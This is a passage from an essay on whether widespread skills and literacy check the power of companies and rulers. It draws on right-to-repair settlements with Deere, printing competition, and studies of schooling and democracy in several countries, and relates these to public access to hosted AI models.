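Under the settlement, Deere has until the end of 2026 to give farmers and independent repair shops the same repair tools as its dealers, on fair and reasonable terms. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson writes in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026) that the price must take account of what farmers and repair shops can afford. Deere must also share future tools once more than half of its American dealer locations have them. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Wisconsin DOJ, Coalition, and FTC Secure Settlement with Deere & Company* (2026) lists the functions farmers will get, including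 making a machine recognise new electronic parts and restarting it after an emissions fault. The order lasts ten years. The settlement still needed Judge Iain Johnston's approval when Farm Policy News published *FTC Settlement Secures Right to Repair for Farmers* (2026).

Farmers had also sued Deere, which agreed in April 2026 to settle for $99 million. Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026) reports that over 200,000 customers are eligible, so an equal split would give each less than $495 before lawyers' fees. The judge has given preliminary approval and will hold a hearing on the settlement's fairness on 19 January 2027. Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer who had been one of the lead plaintiffs, objects that the compensation is too low.

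State laws give farmers little further help. Thirteen states had a repair law by July 2026, but only Colorado's covered farm equipment, according to Faegre Drinker's *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026). Several others, including California and Minnesota, specifically exempt it. A farm repair bill passed the Iowa House in April, according to Iowa Public Radio's *‘Right to repair’ farm equipment bill passes Iowa House* (2026), but Iowa wasn't among the states with a law in July. Congress hasn't passed a general repair law, though the Environmental Protection Agency issued guidance that month on repairs involving emissions systems. Passing laws may not be enough anyway, since Techdirt's *‘Right To Repair’ State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* (2026) argues that states aren't enforcing them.

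The farmers' skill did help them politically. They knew which repairs they could have done themselves, and they lobbied for the law in Colorado. They also had a lot of money at stake, which makes a group easier to organise. Even so, Deere divided its opponents for a time. In 2023 it signed an agreement with the American Farm Bureau Federation, a large farmers' organisation. Farm groups that made such deals promised not to support laws that went further. The FTC alleges that Deere then used its agreement to argue against state repair bills.

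People who use hosted models are in a weaker position than these farmers in one respect, because they have no copy of the model to repair. A farmer already has the tractor and needs only the software to fix it, so a court can help her a great deal by ordering Deere to share that tool.

### Jobs, new firms and bargaining power

Computer skills gave some workers bargaining power, especially the experts whom companies found hardest to replace. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe agreed not to recruit from each other, which they would have had little reason to do if their engineers had been easy to replace. In 2015 a court approved a $415 million settlement of a lawsuit over these agreements, brought on behalf of about 64,000 employees.

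Experts have sometimes changed what a company does as well as what it pays them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. Google also promised not to develop AI for weapons, but the employees gained no lasting power to enforce that promise, and the company dropped it in 2025.

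Computer skills don't give most people bargaining power over software companies. An office worker who is good at spreadsheets may find a better job, but she can't negotiate the price of Excel with Microsoft. Some skilled people did start companies that displaced older ones, and customers often got a better product. But the new companies then had the same reasons to protect their positions. Google began as a project by two Stanford students and is now one of the two companies whose platforms run on nearly all British phones.

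Firefox is evidence that skilled volunteers can weaken an owner's control for everyone. Mozilla, a non-profit, released the browser in 2004 with the help of volunteers, when people used Microsoft's Internet Explorer for over 90% of browsing. By 2010, Firefox had reached about 30%, and Microsoft had started improving its neglected browser again, which benefited even people who never switched. But Mozilla got most of its money from Google, in return for making Google the default search engine, and Google's own browser, Chrome, later came to dominate the market.

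A few thousand skilled people built Firefox, and it became a significant alternative because millions of others used it. Those users only had to download it, which took no special skill. If the same holds for AI, teaching everyone to run a model may be less important than ensuring that enough people can build a good one and have the right to give it away.

Car repair suggests that skill can also keep a market open when the law gives skilled people access to the information they need. Massachusetts passed a law requiring carmakers to share diagnostic information, and in 2014 the industry agreed to follow similar rules nationwide. Independent mechanics could then use their skills on new cars, and drivers who couldn't fix a car themselves could choose between them and the dealer. Carmakers' challenge to a later Massachusetts law on access to the data that newer cars send wirelessly was still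 before an appeals court in July 2026.

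## Whether mass literacy and schooling limited the power of rulers

The farmers who put up telephone lines and the volunteers who wrote Linux faced companies, which can cut people off but, unlike rulers, can't imprison them. Thomas Jefferson believed that schooling would restrain rulers. In a bill of 1779, which Murtin and Wacziarg (2011) quote in *The Democratic Transition*, he wrote that the best way to prevent tyranny was "to illuminate, as far as practicable, the minds of people at large". In 1763, Frederick II of Prussia had made schooling compulsory for country children because he expected it to make them obedient. The two men can both be right only if the effect of schooling depends on what else people are free to read and do.

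### Printers and their competitors

Jay Stanley's comparison of language models with the printing press leaves open how much of the press's effect came from the machine itself and how much depended on the number of people who owned one. In *New media, competition and growth*, Dittmar assembled yearly records of more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 European cities between 1454 and 1600. In *New media and competition*, Dittmar and Seabold then looked at what the firms printed. Cities that produced more business textbooks tended to grow faster, and cities that produced more Protestant works tended to change their institutions. Competition among a city's printers predicted how much of this material they published.

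That could mean that a city full of Protestants attracted printers. To check, Dittmar and Seabold studied what happened after printers died. When an owner-manager died early, the firm's output fell sharply, but new firms entered the city and competition stayed higher for years. A printer's death has little to do with what local readers want, so competition is the more likely reason for any change in the books printed afterwards. The links between competition, content and institutions held up in this test. Axios' *Gutenberg's legacy and populism* (2019) summarises their view as "Competition was everything to the Gutenberg revolution".

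Much of the power the Church lost in the Reformation went to princes and city councils, who took over its property and schools. Ordinary readers got a wider choice of books, but they usually lived under a new official religion.

The English Crown limited competition in printing. In 1557 Mary I gave the Stationers' Company, London's guild of printers and booksellers, a near-monopoly on printing. Its officers could search shops and seize unlicensed books, and they had a commercial reason to be thorough, since illegal presses were competitors. In 1586 the court of Star Chamber confined printing to London, apart from one press each in Oxford and Cambridge. From 1603 the Company held the exclusive right to print the primers from which many children learned to read.

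Parliament abolished Star Chamber in 1641, and controls on printing collapsed. Printers produced fewer than 1,000 titles in 1640 and about 4,000 in 1642. Literacy can't have changed much in two years. Only about 30% of Englishmen could sign their names at the time, and far fewer women. The change was in supply, although a civil war also gave people more to read about. Parliament soon brought licensing back, then let it lapse for good in 1695. The House of Commons' list of objections to licensing dealt mostly with monopoly and the inconvenience to trade, and hardly mentioned free speech.

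### Does schooling produce democracy?

A ruler usually finds it easier to organise supporters than the public does. *Why does democracy need education?* (Glaeser, Ponzetto and Shleifer, 2007) explains how schooling could reduce that advantage. A dictator needs only a small group of supporters, and can reward them well or punish those who don't take part. A democratic movement has many more potential supporters but can offer each of them little, so most leave the work to others. School teaches people to explain themselves, cooperate and persuade, which makes political activity more rewarding and helps them recruit friends.

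Suppose a dictator gets 90% of 1,000 supporters onto the streets, while an opposition with 10,000 sympathisers gets 5% of them. The dictator wins by 900 to 500. If schooling raises turnout by five percentage points on both sides, the opposition wins by 1,000 to 950, because the same increase adds more people to the larger group. If this is right, it partly answers the worry raised by Jeffrey Ding's work that millions of capable people are too scattered to act together. But the theory assumes that the side with more people wins, which is often untrue when one side has an army.

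The argument also doesn't depend on educated people favouring democracy. Glaeser and colleagues point out that students strongly supported Mussolini and Hitler, and they think the evidence that students organise is much better than the evidence that they organise for democracy.

Across 91 countries, the correlation between average schooling in 1960 and democracy is 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match. Schooling also came before democracy. Among countries with the same democracy score in 1960, those with an extra year of schooling gained about 0.8 points more by 2000, on a ten-point scale. Democracy in 1960 didn't predict how much schooling would grow.

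Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *From Education to Democracy?*, doubted that any of this was cause and effect. Suppose one country averages 10 years of schooling and scores 0.9 on a democracy scale from 0 to 1, while another averages 4 years and scores 0.3. Comparing them suggests that each year of schooling adds 0.1. But the countries' different histories might explain both gaps. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore gave each country its own baseline (a fixed effect) and tested whether its score rose above that baseline after its schooling did. If both countries add two years of schooling and neither score changes, the estimated effect of schooling is zero, however large the original gap between their scores.

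Their equation, for data taken every five years, is

$$d_{it} = \alpha d_{i,t-1} + \gamma s_{i,t-1} + \mu_t + \delta_i + u_{it}.$$

Here $d_{it}$ is the democracy score of country $i$ in year $t$, and $s_{i,t-1}$ is its average schooling five years earlier. The term $\mu_t$ captures worldwide trends, $\delta_i$ is the country's permanent baseline, and $u_{it}$ is whatever remains. The dispute is over $\gamma$, the effect of a year of schooling. In data on 108 countries from 1965 to 2000, $\gamma$ was 0.027 without the baselines and −0.005 with them. In the estimate without baselines, $\alpha$ was 0.709, so most of each gain carried over to the next period and the long-run effect was 0.027/(1 − 0.709), or about 0.093.

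The earlier comparisons were evidently much weaker evidence than they had seemed. But although the new study found no sign of an effect, its margin of error, from about −0.042 to 0.032, includes the original estimate of 0.027, so it couldn't rule out an effect that large. Schooling changes slowly, so comparing each country only with itself leaves little variation to learn from. Acemoglu and colleagues say that effects over 50 or 100 years remain possible.

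Glaeser and colleagues also criticized the short period and cited newer work that did find an effect. One of these studies, Amparo Castelló-Climent's *On the Distribution of Education and Democracy*, bears on whether skill has to be widespread. It found that the education of the majority mattered for democracy, rather than the average level. The two can differ because a country where half the people have 12 years of schooling and half have none has the same average as one where everybody has six.

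Murtin and Wacziarg extended the data back to 1870. They found that primary schooling predicted democracy even after accounting for fixed differences between countries, while secondary and higher education mostly didn't. In their preferred estimate, each additional year of average primary schooling adds 0.074 to a country's democracy score. Average primary schooling rose by 2.3 years between 1870 and 2000, which would account for 0.17 of the 0.36 rise in the score, or 47%. Like Glaeser and colleagues, they found little sign that democracy increased schooling.

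This is the best evidence for Jefferson's view, and it fits the idea that learning to read matters more politically than getting a degree. But it relies on the statistical assumption that past changes in schooling are unrelated to a country's permanent characteristics. A baseline also can't remove influences that change over time, such as the growth of cities or trade unions, which might have encouraged both schooling and democracy.

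### Schools built to teach obedience

Many rulers paid for mass schooling, which suggests that they did not see it as a threat to their power. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan finds that, on average, over two-thirds of school-age children were already in primary school a decade before their country first became democratic. In work published in 2022, she argues that governments in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary schooling because a revolt had frightened them. Soldiers could put down a rebellion, but they were expensive and sometimes joined the rebels, while schools might prevent future rebellions by teaching children early to respect authority.

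Paglayan collected enrolment figures for 40 countries from 1828 to 2015 and compared countries that had civil wars with countries that didn't. Under undemocratic governments, about 20% of children aged 5 to 14 were in primary school just before a war. Twenty years later, enrolment was 11.2 percentage points higher than expected from the other countries' trends. Only 12 of the wars took place under such governments, and something else may have changed in those countries at the same time.

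Her study of Chile is more convincing because it deals with the other explanations. In 1859 rebels from the mining province of Atacama came close to overwhelming the government. In his yearly speeches before the rebellion, President Manuel Montt had mentioned primary schools only briefly, and with satisfaction. A month after it ended, he told Congress that teaching the masses proper behaviour was its most urgent task. Congress passed a national schools law in 1860, and most of the new building was in Atacama. Neighbouring Coquimbo had mines too, but the army had beaten the rebels there quickly, and the province got far fewer new schools. The schools do not seem to have been a concession to the rebels, because they taught Catholic doctrine and the rebels had wanted the Church out of public affairs.

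France passed a schools law in 1833 after two years of riots, and enrolment rose from 32% to 71% by the time the monarchy fell in the revolution of 1848. The law's first pupils were then in their twenties. Paglayan says her theory explains what governments wanted from schools, not whether they got it.

The United States doesn't fit the pattern well. Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools*, a review of Paglayan's book *Raised to Obey*, notes that almost all white men could vote before the common school movement began in the 1830s, and that the country never adopted a national curriculum. American schools may have served democracy better partly because voters already controlled the people who ran them. Enslaved people had no such control, and several states restricted teaching them to read for fear of revolt.

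Modern surveys suggest that political teaching in schools has some lasting effect. *Children of the State*, which uses reforms that kept pupils in 15 European countries at school longer, finds that ideological teaching increases support for autocratic leaders. Österman's *Educating Democrats or Autocrats?*, which also uses European reforms, finds that extra schooling did not affect whether people supported democracy in principle, but it made those who had studied under a dictatorship less satisfied with democracy later, and those who had studied under a democracy more satisfied. *Does Education Indoctrinate?* (2018), which covers over 300,000 people in 96 countries, finds that more educated people had more independent political values everywhere, but that the difference was smaller in autocracies. Authoritarian schools seem to weaken the liberating effect of education without reversing it.

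### Scholarship girls in Kenya

Surveys like these can't easily separate the effects of schooling from differences in who stays in school. Friedman, Kremer and colleagues avoided this problem in *Education as Liberation?* (2016) by using an experiment. In 2001 a Dutch charity offered scholarships in 34 randomly chosen primary schools in Busia, a poor district of western Kenya, while 35 other schools served as a comparison group. Girls in the sixth grade whose exam results put them in the top 15% won about $38 over two years. Whole classes worked harder, including girls with little chance of winning.

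Four to five years later, the researchers surveyed 1,387 of the young women, then aged 17 to 21. Those from the scholarship schools still had better test scores, and about 39% had attended secondary school, compared with 30% of the others. They were less willing to accept that men may beat their wives and children. On a scale from 0 to 1, average agreement was 0.25 in the comparison group and about 0.07 lower in the scholarship group. Fewer women in the scholarship group had married a man their parents helped choose, though that result was only marginally significant. They also knew more about politics and were less satisfied with Kenya's democracy and economy.

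These results fit Jefferson's hopes for education, and they are more striking because the schools were strict, with rote learning and corporal punishment. But the young women were no more likely to intend to vote, join community groups or feel that they could influence politics. Friedman and colleagues also found what they call suggestive evidence that the women had become more willing to accept political violence. Many were barely old enough to vote, so the experiment can't show what they did later in life, and it covers only girls from one rural district. It does show that people can stop accepting authority without gaining any means of changing it.

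### Voters in Zimbabwe

Schooling changed much more in Zimbabwe. White governments had deliberately kept most black children out of secondary school. After majority rule began in 1980, the new government opened secondary schools to black children, and the share of primary school leavers who continued to secondary school rose from 25% in 1979 to 78% in 1986. Croke, Grossman and colleagues (2016), in *Deliberate Disengagement*, used the reform to study how education affects people under Robert Mugabe's government, which held regular elections but used violence and fraud to avoid losing them.

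A study of the expansion of schooling in Zimbabwe in 1980 compared black Zimbabweans who were 13 or younger that year, and so could benefit fully, with those who were 17 or older and had mostly missed their chance. The two groups were born only a few years apart and lived through much the same events. Surveys between 1999 and 2012 showed that the additional schooling had made people better off, more interested in politics, and more supportive of democracy and the main opposition party. But it had also made them less likely to vote, contact a local councillor or attend a community meeting.

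Croke and colleagues think educated people stayed away on purpose, because they believed that taking part was useless or made the regime look legitimate. Their evidence is that the gap in participation shrank after the 2008 election, which the opposition nearly won and which led to a period of shared government. They found no sign that educated people faced more violence or had weaker ties to the networks that trade favours for votes.

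Wartime loyalty could also explain the gap. People who were 17 or older in 1980 had come of age during the war against white rule, which may have tied them more closely to Mugabe's party and its meetings. Comparing neighbouring birth years reduces this problem but can't remove it. Still, a difference in loyalty wouldn't readily explain why the gap narrowed after 2008.

Schooling has had different political effects elsewhere in Africa. Croke and colleagues cite research finding that a similar expansion of schooling in 1976 increased voting and attendance at meetings in Nigeria, where elections were more competitive. *When does education increase political participation?* (2023) uses a school reform in Senegal to argue that educated citizens take part more when democratic institutions are strong enough to be worth defending. In Zimbabwe, the people best able to judge the government mostly withdrew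 from politics, which probably benefited those in power. Brookings' *Understanding the Evolution and State of Democracy in Zimbabwe* (2025) still describes the country as a militarised electoral authoritarian regime.

### Soviet literacy

The Soviet Union is the hardest case to reconcile with Jefferson's view. In December 1919 Lenin's government ordered everyone between 8 and 50 who couldn't read to learn. According to censuses, literacy among people aged 9 to 49 rose from about 28% in the Russian Empire in 1897 to 57% in the Soviet Union in 1926 and 87% in 1939. Few governments have taught so many people to read so quickly. In 1937 and 1938, towards the end of this campaign, the Soviet government shot about 680,000 of its citizens.

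From 1922 a central censorship office limited what Soviet citizens could read by checking what publishers printed. Dissidents later retyped forbidden works with carbon paper, which gave them perhaps half a dozen legible copies at a time, while *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, printed about ten million copies a day. Membership of organisations was very high, but the Party controlled the trade unions, youth leagues and clubs. Glaeser and colleagues leave the most autocratic countries out of their comparison of group membership because people there often have to join.

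Education levels don't explain when the system ended. Acemoglu and colleagues note that some socialist countries were already highly educated in the 1980s and saw no marked rise in schooling before their governments fell. Their results hardly changed when they left out all the socialist countries. In the Soviet Union, the supply of information did change. Mikhail Gorbachev relaxed censorship from 1986 and allowed competitive elections in 1989, and by 1990 the weekly *Argumenty i Fakty* was selling over 30 million copies. As in England in 1641, people who could already read now had far more to read.

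A literate population made that opening much harder to reverse. But the ruler began it, during an economic crisis and after nearly every adult had been able to read for almost fifty years. Literacy may have contributed over that time by producing engineers and officials who knew how badly the economy worked. *Don't be late for school again*, a dissertation on education and support for democracy, finds that higher education under authoritarian rule weakens support for the regime, though less so when the economy is strong. By the late 1980s the Soviet economy was too weak to offset that effect.

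### When competence became power

A ruler's control over lessons seems to matter less than Frederick II hoped. Kenyan girls became less deferential even though their schools demanded deference, and Soviet pupils later bought uncensored newspapers as soon as they could. Someone who learns to read from an official textbook can also read a banned pamphlet.

Literate people can read another account of events only if someone publishes it, so competing suppliers of information matter more than literacy. Competing suppliers aren't enough, though. Zimbabwe had a legal opposition that offered voters another account of events, but the voters most likely to believe that account didn't vote.

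Poland is the best case for the importance of free association. Its people were about as literate as Soviet citizens and lived under a similar system, but they had an independent Catholic Church and a large underground press. In 1980 striking workers forced the government to accept a free trade union, Solidarity, which soon had about ten million members. They had leverage because the state needed their labour, and some writers expect AI to remove that kind of leverage. The army crushed the union in December 1981. In June 1989, after the Soviet Union had stopped propping up its allies, Solidarity won every seat it could contest in the lower house and 99 of the 100 in the Senate. Polish workers were no more literate than in 1981, but their organisation had survived underground, so they could act when the threat of force receded.

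Skill in using AI resembles literacy when it carries over to other companies' models. A course that teaches one company's model can still prepare people to question another's answers, as Soviet schools prepared people to read *Argumenty i Fakty*. But a hosted model is easier to control than a book. The Stationers' Company had to find and seize each forbidden copy, whereas a model owner, or a government that directs it, can change the answers for everyone at once. The owner can also see what each user asks.

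AI may do less than school to help people organise. Glaeser and colleagues expect education to favour democracy mainly because pupils spend years learning to deal with one another. Most people practise alone with a chatbot, and some heavy users in the South Korean study had stopped asking colleagues and friends for help. But AI could also make it much easier to write a petition, find allies or run a union branch. Nobody has yet tested which effect is larger. A trial would have to record whether people who learn to use AI join and organise more groups, as well as how much more they get done.
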